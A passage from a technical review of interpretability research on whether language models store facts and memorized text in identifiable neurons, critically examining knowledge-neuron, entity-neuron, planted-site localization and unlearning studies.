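The eight neurons that recurred on at least 16 of the 20 prompts account for nearly all of this overlap, at least 6.4 of the 7.3. A neuron that scores highly for both "Paris" and "Jupiter" is unlikely to store either, so the overlap is good evidence that the score picks up general-purpose neurons. But about 13 neurons per prompt are not in this group. If the layer has any neurons specific to Paris, they should be among those 13, and the paper doesn't report whether those 13 change from fact to fact.

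The paper doesn't describe a paraphrase filter like the one in the original method, but a filter probably wouldn't have removed the eight shared neurons. They recur across different facts in different wordings, so they would presumably also recur across wordings of one fact. Niu and colleagues' grammar search supports this, because it used the filter on the same model and still found some of the eight. It listed neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer for "himself", neurons 740 and 2044 for singular nouns, and neuron 2173 for singular verbs. All five belong to the group of 27, and all but neuron 740 are among the eight.

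Similarly, one neuron in the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B is on Niu and colleagues' lists for singular nouns, singular pronouns such as "himself", and plural verbs. These words don't share a grammatical number, but they typically lack the final "s" of the alternatives ("stores", "themselves", "has"), so the neuron may respond to a feature as shallow as spelling.

The filter would have mattered more for the other 13 neurons. A method has to compare different facts to remove the shared neurons, as Dai and colleagues did before they edited a fact.

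### Why zeroing them raised the right answer

Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points. *Darkness Visible* attributes this to the neurons pushing the model's predictions toward function words.

That explanation is plausible, but it conflicts with the definition of the score, which is positive only for neurons that raise the answer's probability. Neurons that make "the" more likely and "Paris" less likely should therefore have negative scores, and the original method would never select them. The paper doesn't say how it treated the sign, but the simplest explanation is that it ranked neurons by the size of their scores and ignored whether they were positive or negative. In that case, the rise is what we would expect from the scores, and it is little evidence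 about the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected for raising the answer's probability. Interactions between the neurons could also reverse the effect, but that seems a less likely explanation for a rise on 17 of 20 prompts. The paper reports no comparison with random neurons.

Four of the 27 neurons in the group (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are also "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small, which make the model less confident without much affecting which word it ranks first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied such neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Entropy neurons write large values in directions that the output matrix almost ignores. The model rescales the running total before computing the word scores, so a larger total shrinks all the scores and evens out the probabilities.

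Zeroing an entropy neuron would raise the probability of any answer the model already favoured, whether or not it was a fact. This could explain part of the 8-point rise without any routing, but probably not all of it, because only neuron 2910 is also among the eight that recurred across facts. Neuron 2910's apparent push toward function words is compatible with this role, because ranking the vocabulary by a neuron's value vector shows which words it favours most, but not whether it favours them enough to matter.

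### Where the fact comes from

*Darkness Visible* also tests more directly whether the last layer supplies facts. For 160 prompts, it adds up the contributions of the layer's neurons outside the group and checks where the sum ranks the correct answer. The answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, mostly ones with few sensible completions, such as "300,000 km per second". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France, although the full model ranked it fifth.

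This is better evidence against storage than the zeroing test because it examines the neurons' output. It still isn't decisive, because the layer could raise "Paris" above "Rome" and "Berlin" while raising thousands of unrelated words even more. The rank of "Paris" among all 50,257 tokens wouldn't show that the layer favored it over the other capitals. In a smaller test with five pairs of countries, copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's never transferred the capital. The paper treats this test only as an illustration.

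Earlier feed-forward layers might store capitals even if the last layer doesn't. The paper says attention supplies the fact, but attention moves information that other layers may have written. Its direct evidence is also weak, because disabling attention heads lowered the answer's probability by only 1.4 percentage points. The paper accepts earlier findings that feed-forward layers in the middle of a network promote correct answers, and reports that no other layer in GPT-2 Small has a group like the 27. Its conclusions about routing therefore apply to one layer of one small model.

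They don't transfer easily to BERT, which reads the text on both sides of the blank and which the paper doesn't test. Zeroing the selected neurons in BERT *lowered* the probability of the correct answer by 29%. The difference might come from the models or from how the two studies chose their neurons. To find out, someone would have to run the original selection on all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with signed scores and the paraphrase filter.

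## Whether a fact has one fixed set of neurons

The paraphrase filter in the Knowledge Neurons method works only if different wordings of a fact rely on some of the same neurons. If "The capital of Ireland is ___" and "Ireland's capital, ___" relied on entirely different neurons, the filter would discard them all as false positives, even though each group helped BERT answer one of the prompts. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in three next-token models. For most facts in the two larger models, the neurons identified for different wordings barely overlapped.

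### How much the lists overlap

For each ParaRel fact, Chen and colleagues made a separate list of neurons for every wording. Their consistency score is the number of neurons on more than one list divided by the number of distinct neurons across all the lists. Suppose three wordings give the lists A, B, C; A, D, E; and A, B, F. Two of the six neurons (A and B) are on more than one list, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter version would count only A, which is on every list, and give 0.17. The looser version is therefore more favorable to the assumption that a fact has one fixed set of neurons.

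They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold, and repeated the test with three scoring methods, all based on integrated gradients:

| Model | Inconsistent by the Knowledge Neurons score | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average consistency, consistent facts | Average consistency, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
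| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Even the facts classed as "consistent" have fairly low consistency scores. The average score over all facts is about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in Llama-2-7B and 0.05 in Llama-3-8B. This means that in Llama-3-8B, the newest model, only about one in twenty of the neurons on a fact's lists recurs in a second wording.

Some disagreement is expected, because the neurons that Dai and colleagues' filter removes lower the measured consistency here. The cut-off also adds apparent disagreement. If the limit is 20% of the top score, a neuron that reaches 21% on one prompt and 19% on another counts as a mismatch, although its role has hardly changed. Niu and colleagues' measure, which compares whole patterns of scores instead of lists, gave higher consistency figures for facts in GPT-2.

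Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant gap between consistent and inconsistent facts. But they sorted the facts by the same score they then compared, so the two groups were bound to differ. Comparing two different facts with the same wording would be more informative. If "The capital of Ireland is" shared more neurons with "The capital of France is" than with "Ireland's capital,", the neuron lists would depend more on the wording than on the fact.

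### Erasing a fact under one wording

The editing experiment is better evidence, because it measures what the neurons do and not only whether their names match. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording, then tested that wording, the other wordings and unrelated questions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated questions preserved | Rise in perplexity |
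|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's list | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's list | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | All wordings' lists | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' lists | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For consistent facts, the edit's success did not depend on the wording. For inconsistent facts, the edit almost never carried over to other wordings, much as DEPN's edit protected phone numbers mainly against near-copies of the training prompt. GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B show the same contrast between consistent and inconsistent facts. On other wordings, GPT-2 scored 0.47 for consistent facts and 0.09 for inconsistent ones, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.34 and 0.11.

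Erasing the neurons for all the wordings at once raised success on inconsistent facts to 0.40. But this edit also more than doubled perplexity and preserved only half of the unrelated answers, so the model may have lost the target facts because it was losing facts in general. The experiment has no control that erases an equal number of random neurons.

### Do neurons belong to the question?

Chen and colleagues propose replacing knowledge localization with query localization, the hypothesis that neurons are tied to a particular wording of the question and that attention selects which ones the model uses to answer it.

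To support the first part, they suppressed and boosted neurons and measured the probability of the answer. For inconsistent facts, a wording's own neurons had a much larger effect than the neurons for other wordings. This result was likely from the start, because they chose each wording's neurons using a score that estimates the neurons' effect on that wording.

For the second part, Chen and colleagues found the positions in the text that receive the most attention and turned that attention down. The activations of the neurons for the current wording fell, and so did the probability of the answer. The neurons for other wordings changed little. Turning the attention up had a much smaller effect on the answer. They conclude that attention selects neurons and doesn't store facts. But a neuron at the end of the prompt gets its information about Ireland through attention, so cutting off that information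 would reduce its activation whether or not there were other neurons to select from.

One of their own results suggests that the wordings have more in common than the lists imply. They gave each neuron a new score that rewards a high average across wordings and penalizes variation:

score = β₁ × average − β₂ × standard deviation

where β₁ and β₂ are constants. Erasing the neurons that this score selected for inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B succeeded on other wordings at a rate of 0.30, while perplexity rose by 9%. The comparable rate for consistent facts was 0.33. So even inconsistent facts seem to have some neurons that matter under several wordings, and the separate lists miss them. Since the average covers all the wordings of a fact, however, the test doesn't show whether the edit would carry over to a new one. It also failed about 70% of the time.

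### Several groups that give the same answer

A model might have several sets of neurons that can produce the same answer, even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen and colleagues described "degenerate" knowledge neurons. Suppressing some of them leaves the answer correct, but suppressing all of them doesn't. The term comes from biology, where different structures can perform the same function while each also has functions of its own. Degenerate neurons are therefore not exact duplicates, and deleting a group that seems redundant for one fact could damage others.

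The 2023 version worked only with pairs of neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended it to groups of any size, in three steps:

1. Find a fact's knowledge neurons with AMIG, the method from the 2023 paper.
2. Measure the distance between neurons in neighbouring layers as 1 divided by the strength of their connection, and gradually raise a distance limit. Neurons closer than the limit join the same cluster. Keep the clusters that last over a wide range of limits.
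3. Of these, keep the clusters that can produce the answer with high probability.

For example, suppose neurons A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 2.5 apart, and the nearest other neuron is 10 away. The cluster of A and B forms at 2 and C joins it at 2.5, so it lasts for only 0.5. The cluster of A, B and C lasts from 2.5 to 10, so the method keeps it. The distances are a simplification, since two feed-forward neurons in a transformer have no direct connection and one can influence the other only through the running total.

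Chen and colleagues then suppressed the clusters one after another in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. As long as one cluster remained, the probability of the answer fell by less than about 20%. When they suppressed the last one, the total drop jumped to about 40% to 60%. They took this jump as a sign that each cluster can express the fact on its own.

There is a simpler way to get the same pattern. Suppose three clusters each add 2 to the answer's score before the softmax, and the answer leads its only serious rival by 5.5:

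| Clusters suppressed | Lead over the rival | Probability of the answer | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 99.6% | – |
| 1 | 3.5 | 97.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 18% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 62% |

Here the clusters make equal contributions that add up. The last one looks decisive only because the softmax is nearly flat when the answer has a large lead. If the clusters were real backups, the answer's score before the softmax would also change suddenly, so repeating the experiment with that score would help distinguish the two explanations.

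Chen and colleagues' measure of suddenness can also be misleading. It subtracts the average of the earlier falls from the final fall, then divides by the standard deviation of the earlier falls. If three earlier falls were 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.2% and the last was 6.0%, the measure would be about 11, even though a fall of 6% would hardly mean that the model had lost the fact. That is close to the average of 11.63 that they report for Llama-2-7B.

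The suppression test covers one fact at a time, so it can't show whether each cluster also helps with other facts, which is the other half of the definition. Suppressing every cluster also still leaves about half of the answer's probability. If the clusters are backups, there must be more backups that the search didn't find.

A training experiment provides separate evidence that the clusters matter. Chen and colleagues trained both models to give new, false answers to 3,334 facts, allowing all the weights to change. The neurons that changed most overlapped by 80% to 82% with the degenerate neurons, by 52% to 61% with ordinary knowledge neurons, and by at most 3% with random ones. However, the gradient for a value vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so training tends to change any neuron highly active on a fact. Comparing the degenerate neurons with other highly active neurons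 would have been a stronger test than comparing them with random ones.

### Routes through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for alternative sets of whole layers through which a model can recall the same fact. It tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. One such prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for which the correct answer is "German".

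They first found where the model finishes processing the name. They copied the vector at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, which kept it from changing further. The earliest layer at which the model still output "German" marks the end of the necessary processing. On average, this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting from 0.

Next they searched for layers that the model could skip when processing Merkel's name. To test a set of layers, they replaced the name's activations there with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it could skip those layers. The search finds the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats from the layer where that jump ends. In their illustration, jumping from the start to layer 5 changes the answer but jumping to layer 4 doesn't, so the search continues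 from layer 4 and jumps to layer 8.

They then repeated the search without requiring the route to end where the model normally finishes:

| Average | Llama, main route | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main route | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, including the initial word vector | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

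In Qwen, 78.6% of the main routes skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, so the word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better. Redundancy is similar in both models, with an alternative route for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the early part of one route worked with the later part of the other. These counts are probably too low, because the search always takes the longest jump and so misses many combinations.

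An alternative route may share parts with the main one, as long as the two aren't identical. Finding one doesn't prove that the model holds a second copy of the fact, because a layer can be necessary for preparing the vector for a later layer without storing anything about Merkel. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the models use the alternative routes in normal operation or only when an experiment forces them to. The depth of these routes also depends on the experiment. When the researchers removed the misleading information about Bill Gates from the skipped layers, the alternative routes ended about three or four layers later.

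The end of a route doesn't always contain all the information needed for the correct answer either. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only the final vector for the name and replaced everything before it, Llama stopped answering correctly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. The models apparently also use earlier versions of the name when they process later words in the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with a fact being stored in one place, and a method that scores neurons only at the end of the prompt can't detect any of it.

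### One neuron for Barack Obama

The best evidence for a small, stable set of neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, but its neurons correspond to entities (people, places and other named things), not to facts. The study measured each neuron's activation at the last token of a name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and expressed it relative to the neuron's usual range on 399 generic prompts. It then ranked neurons by

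stability = average² / standard deviation

so a neuron with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32, while one with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 scores only 10. The study did this for 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of them, the top neuron was in the first six.

Many of these neurons still ranked first when the name was written differently. Neuron 10941 in layer 2 ranked first for "Barack Obama" and for most misspellings of his name. Another neuron ranked first for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. Further training to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

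The method differs from the Knowledge Neurons search in what it holds constant:

| | Knowledge neuron | Entity neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every prompt | Subject, relation and answer | Subject |
| Different in every prompt | Wording | The attribute in question |
| Position in the text | The blank | The last token of the name |
| Basis for selection | Effect on the answer's probability | Strong, steady activation |

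A neuron specific to the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital should have little effect on answers about Ireland's currency. A neuron for Ireland in general should affect answers about both the capital and the currency, but not answers about France.

To test this, the study suppressed each entity's top neuron and compared questions about that entity with questions about others. For Obama, a normalized recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test. But the suppression was much stronger than setting the neuron's activation to zero. It multiplied the activation by negative numbers down to −3, which reverses the neuron's effect and makes it up to three times as strong as usual. A neuron can therefore pass this test even if the model could recall the entity just as well without it.

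The reverse test replaced the name with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and then activated one neuron. The study used 109 questions about the 131 entities, all questions the model could answer when given the real name. A response counted as correct if the right answer's first token was among the model's five most probable tokens.

| What the model received at X | Correct answers |
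|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

The result is convincing because the control with another entity's neuron shows that not just any strong intervention would work. But the same neuron is used for different questions about an entity, so other weights must supply each answer. The 63.3% is also somewhat inflated, because the study tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the usual difference from the average, and kept the best one. If the results are counted by entity instead of by question, one neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities.

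In other model families, far fewer neurons passed. The activation test in this table uses a stricter standard, which compares the answer's probability with its level when the real name is present:

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

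Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons seem to respond to a word more than to an entity. The same neuron ranked first for Troy and Helen of Troy, another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and a third for Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures activation at that word. This explanation is less likely for Obama and Paris, whose results were stable across misspellings and scripts.

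The findings on entity neurons and query localization are compatible. Rewording a question about Ireland could change which late neurons contribute at the end of the prompt, while the same early neuron responds to "Ireland" every time. The alternative routes in Qwen3 8B suggest that later layers can sometimes identify the entity instead. Zeroing the entity neurons, without reversing them, would show whether later layers compensate for their loss.

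### Neurons or features?

If a fact involves many neurons that also help with other facts, the neuron may be the wrong unit to study. *The Knowledge Microscope* argues for studying features instead, which sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations. Gemma-2-2B has about 230,000 neurons and was trained on around 2 trillion tokens, so most neurons presumably have to help with several facts.

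Its experiments on ParaRel favour features over neurons in three ways. Removing a single highly active feature lowered the probability of the answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted the activations of features about four times as well as those of neurons. The third experiment raised the share of prompts about five chosen relations from 0% to 100%. The features for those relations became steadily more active as the share rose, while the neurons were already active at 0% and changed little.

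The comparison of effects isn't entirely fair. The best features came from the running total after the feed-forward layer, which includes everything attention and earlier layers have added. Features from the feed-forward activations are more comparable to neurons, and they had a smaller effect, though still a much larger one than neurons had. Removing a feature also means replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, so errors in the copy may cause some of the damage. The neurons AMIG selects also aren't necessarily typical of the model's neurons.

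Several studies from 2026 argue the opposite. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace a model's behaviour to as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder first.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

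Cammarata explains the change by saying that neurons which seem to mix unrelated things often began by detecting one thing and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons only seem mixed because the tools are poor. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool covered only the preceding text, not the next word, which was often "boat". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, including what counts as one thing.

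In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its feed-forward subnetworks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

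A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures cover everything a model does to predict a token, including grammar and style, so they don't measure how many neurons a fact takes. They do show that a handful of neurons is a tiny part of what any single prediction needs.

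In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. On their account, a fact is spread across many neurons, but researchers can still interpret its parts.

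One of their examples is a neuron that has a clear meaning but isn't specific to one fact. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. A method that scores neurons by their effect on the answer could select it for either fact. But the connection between "John" and each subject must lie in the parts of the model that activate the neuron, so zeroing it would weaken both answers without removing either connection.

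## Tests in which the storage site is known in advance

If two attribution methods select the same neurons, both may be right, or both may be making the same mistake. Methods based on integrated gradients are especially likely to agree because they compute similar quantities. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that grading one method against another is circular because it measures only their agreement. Zeroing the selected neurons isn't an independent test either, since the Knowledge Neurons score already estimates the effect of zeroing.

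One way to test a localization method is to choose the storage site in advance. If a model learns a text while only certain weights can change, everything that training adds about the text must be in those weights. Researchers can then run the method on the trained model and measure how much of the site it finds.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had been trained on older data, so the sentences were new to them. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model and randomly picked 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons, about 37 in the smallest GPT-2 and 524 in Pythia-6.9B. They then trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had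 memorized the sentence.

They then compared five ways of finding the neurons:

- Zero-out sets each neuron's activation to zero separately and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients scales a whole layer up from zero and averages each neuron's scores over the tokens.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.
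- Slimming trains a mask that keeps the sentence predictable with as few neurons as possible.
- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes each mask value toward 0 or 1.

The integrated-gradients version follows the *knowledge neurons* reimplementation. It averages over separate token probabilities, so it is closer to the formula in the 2024 follow-up to DEPN than to DEPN's log score.

The table shows the share of planted neurons that each method recovered. In the first four columns, the methods selected 0.1% of the neurons in each layer, about as many as Chang and colleagues had trained. In the last column, the methods selected 0.5%.

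| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
| Zero-out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Activations | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

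Integrated gradients did far better than chance, but in the three larger models it missed at least 70% of the planted neurons when it selected 0.1% of neurons. Selecting more neurons helped only a little. In Pythia-6.9B, selecting 0.5% found 39.6% of the planted neurons, but about 12 in every 13 selected neurons were wrong. When Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in 1% of this model's neurons and selected 1%, integrated gradients recovered only 12.8% of the planted neurons, and Hard Concrete recovered 36.8%.

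The scores for zero-out and integrated gradients are close, as we would expect if both estimate the effect of removing one neuron. More steps in the integrated gradients sweep don't seem to help. Chang and colleagues tried between 20 and 300 steps on a small set of texts and saw no improvement.

Chang and colleagues rank activations last overall, but in both Pythia models activations beat integrated gradients on the 0.1% test. The way the researchers planted the sentences may explain this. Training changes the active neurons in the chosen set most and barely changes the inactive ones. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "correct" neurons may therefore hold almost nothing, so even a perfect method might not find them all. But this can't be the main reason integrated gradients did poorly, because Hard Concrete found 82.3% of the same neurons with the larger selection.

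Chang and colleagues think the learned masks did better because they adjust many neurons at once. Integrated gradients scales only one layer at a time, so it can miss neurons that have backups in other layers. The masks were also much faster. For one 80-token passage in Pythia-6.9B, Slimming took 12 seconds and Hard Concrete about a minute, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients and 8.5 hours for zero-out.

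*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer learned-mask method that also outperformed integrated gradients, though on a benchmark without planted sites. That benchmark measures how well the highest-ranked components preserve a model's behaviour, which is close to what the mask is trained to do.

### Deleting text that models had already memorized

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that models had memorized during their original training. They collected 500 test passages for each Pythia model and 100 for GPT-2 XL. Each model could reproduce the rest of a passage almost word for word when given the opening. They took one passage at a time, zeroed the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the bottom one, and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in the others.

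These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, which predicted 99.7% of the tokens correctly before the edit:

| Method | Neurons zeroed | Fall in accuracy on the target (points) | Fall on other memorized passages (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Slimming | 0.5% | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
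| Activations | 0.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Choosing neurons at random had almost no effect here, whereas in DEPN's experiment zeroing a similar share at random produced half of the drop in exposure. Exposure is the more sensitive measure, because a small disturbance can push a phone number down a list of ten billion but rarely changes which token a model ranks first in a passage it has memorized.

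Neither integrated gradients nor Hard Concrete is consistently more selective. When both zero 0.5% of the neurons, integrated gradients seems to do less damage to other passages, but it also erases less. Hard Concrete with only 0.1% erases nearly as much as integrated gradients with 0.5%, and does slightly less damage to other passages. In Pythia-2.8B the same comparison favours integrated gradients, which lowered accuracy on other passages by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

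Damage to other passages tended to affect related ones. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also hurt recall of other addresses. The same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and one small set of neurons mattered for both the order of the planets and the order of the zodiac signs. Either the methods fail to find the neurons specific to a passage, or the model stores related passages in shared neurons. Tests with planted sentences can't distinguish between these explanations, because each model received only one sentence.

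### Why memorized text is hard to separate

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to store memorized text in the same parts of a model that support its general abilities. They trained models of about 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used Chang and colleagues' code to apply integrated gradients and Hard Concrete.

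Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively with little damage to the model. It worked less well on the natural stories, and removing them did more damage with both methods. These results are mildly encouraging for DEPN, because a phone number is more like a random string than a story. But the digits of one phone number can still share neurons with those of another.

A simple example shows why training might store a memorized story partly in weights that other stories use. Suppose a repeated story has two features, one shared with many stories and one unique to it, each with a value of 1. To memorize the story, the model has to raise an output by 1. Raising only the unique feature's weight would make the memory easy to delete. But both weights have the same gradient, so gradient descent raises each by 0.5. Deleting the memory then means changing the shared feature's weight,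 which affects other stories.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version for a two-layer linear network, in which training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, that sum is 0.5 if both weights change and 1 if only one does. The proof assumes that a model can store the story in shared features without making its other predictions worse. This may not always hold in real training, so the theorem shows that mixing can happen but doesn't establish how much occurs in a large language model.

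### Setting neurons aside during training

If the problem starts in training, reserving some neurons for memorized text might prevent it. Ghosal and colleagues first tried a strict division, in which repeated stories updated only the reserved neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly and predicted new stories less well than an ordinary model, even with every neuron active. Removing the reserved neurons made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on.

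They attribute the growing damage to co-adaptation. The reserved neurons are active while the other neurons are trained, so the other neurons come to depend on their output. Restricting a text's updates to certain neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that those neurons can be deleted safely.

The alternative, memorization sinks, keeps 70% of each layer's neurons active for every text and puts the other 30% in a pool. Each text has an identifier that determines which part of the pool is active, so the same part is active every time the text appears. In the shared neurons, training on other texts tends to overwrite whatever is specific to one text. The pool neurons are active less often, so less is overwritten there and more of the memorized text builds up. Switching the pool neurons on and off also makes the rest of the model less likely to depend on them.

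After training, Ghosal and colleagues removed the whole pool. The model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and its loss on the repeated stories rose to about two-thirds of the level in a model that hadn't memorized them. This was a better trade-off than either integrated gradients or Hard Concrete achieved on an ordinary model. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the pool closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

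The method has to recognize repeated texts during training, so it can't be used on a model that has already been trained. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues also removed the memorized part of all the texts at once, which is a different task from deleting one person's details. They did not test whether an attacker could still extract the stories.

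### Planting personal details in scattered weights

LACUNA tests unlearning with storage sites that are known in advance. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 synthetic profiles, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own 5% of the weights, chosen individually at random from everything except the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Then they continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of profiles, questions about them and ordinary text. Training on a profile could update only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could update all the weights.

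The details to forget come from three of the groups, and the details to keep come from three others. Each group has 5% of the eligible weights, so the forget site is 15% of them. Boglioni and colleagues also tried 1% and 2% per group, but neither model memorized enough of the profiles. With 5%, both models memorized enough for the tests, though less than when all the weights could change. Their performance on general benchmarks hardly changed.

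The precision score is the probability that unlearning changes a randomly chosen planted weight more than a randomly chosen weight outside the site. If two planted weights change by 3 and 1, and two others change by 2 and 0, the planted weight changes more in three of the four possible pairs, so precision is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues also scored the weights by several other measures, including whether unlearning reversed what planting had done, and reported the highest precision for each method.

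They tested three unlearning methods. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, changes feed-forward output matrices in a few layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which weight matrices to train. For comparison, they also tested OracleGrad, which is given the true storage site and trains only the weights there, raising the loss on the details to forget and lowering it on those to keep.

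None of the three is a neuron-scoring method, so LACUNA doesn't directly test Knowledge Neurons or DEPN. These are the results for forgetting email addresses:

| Model | Method | Tokens still correct, details to forget | Tokens still correct, details to keep | Change on general knowledge test (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
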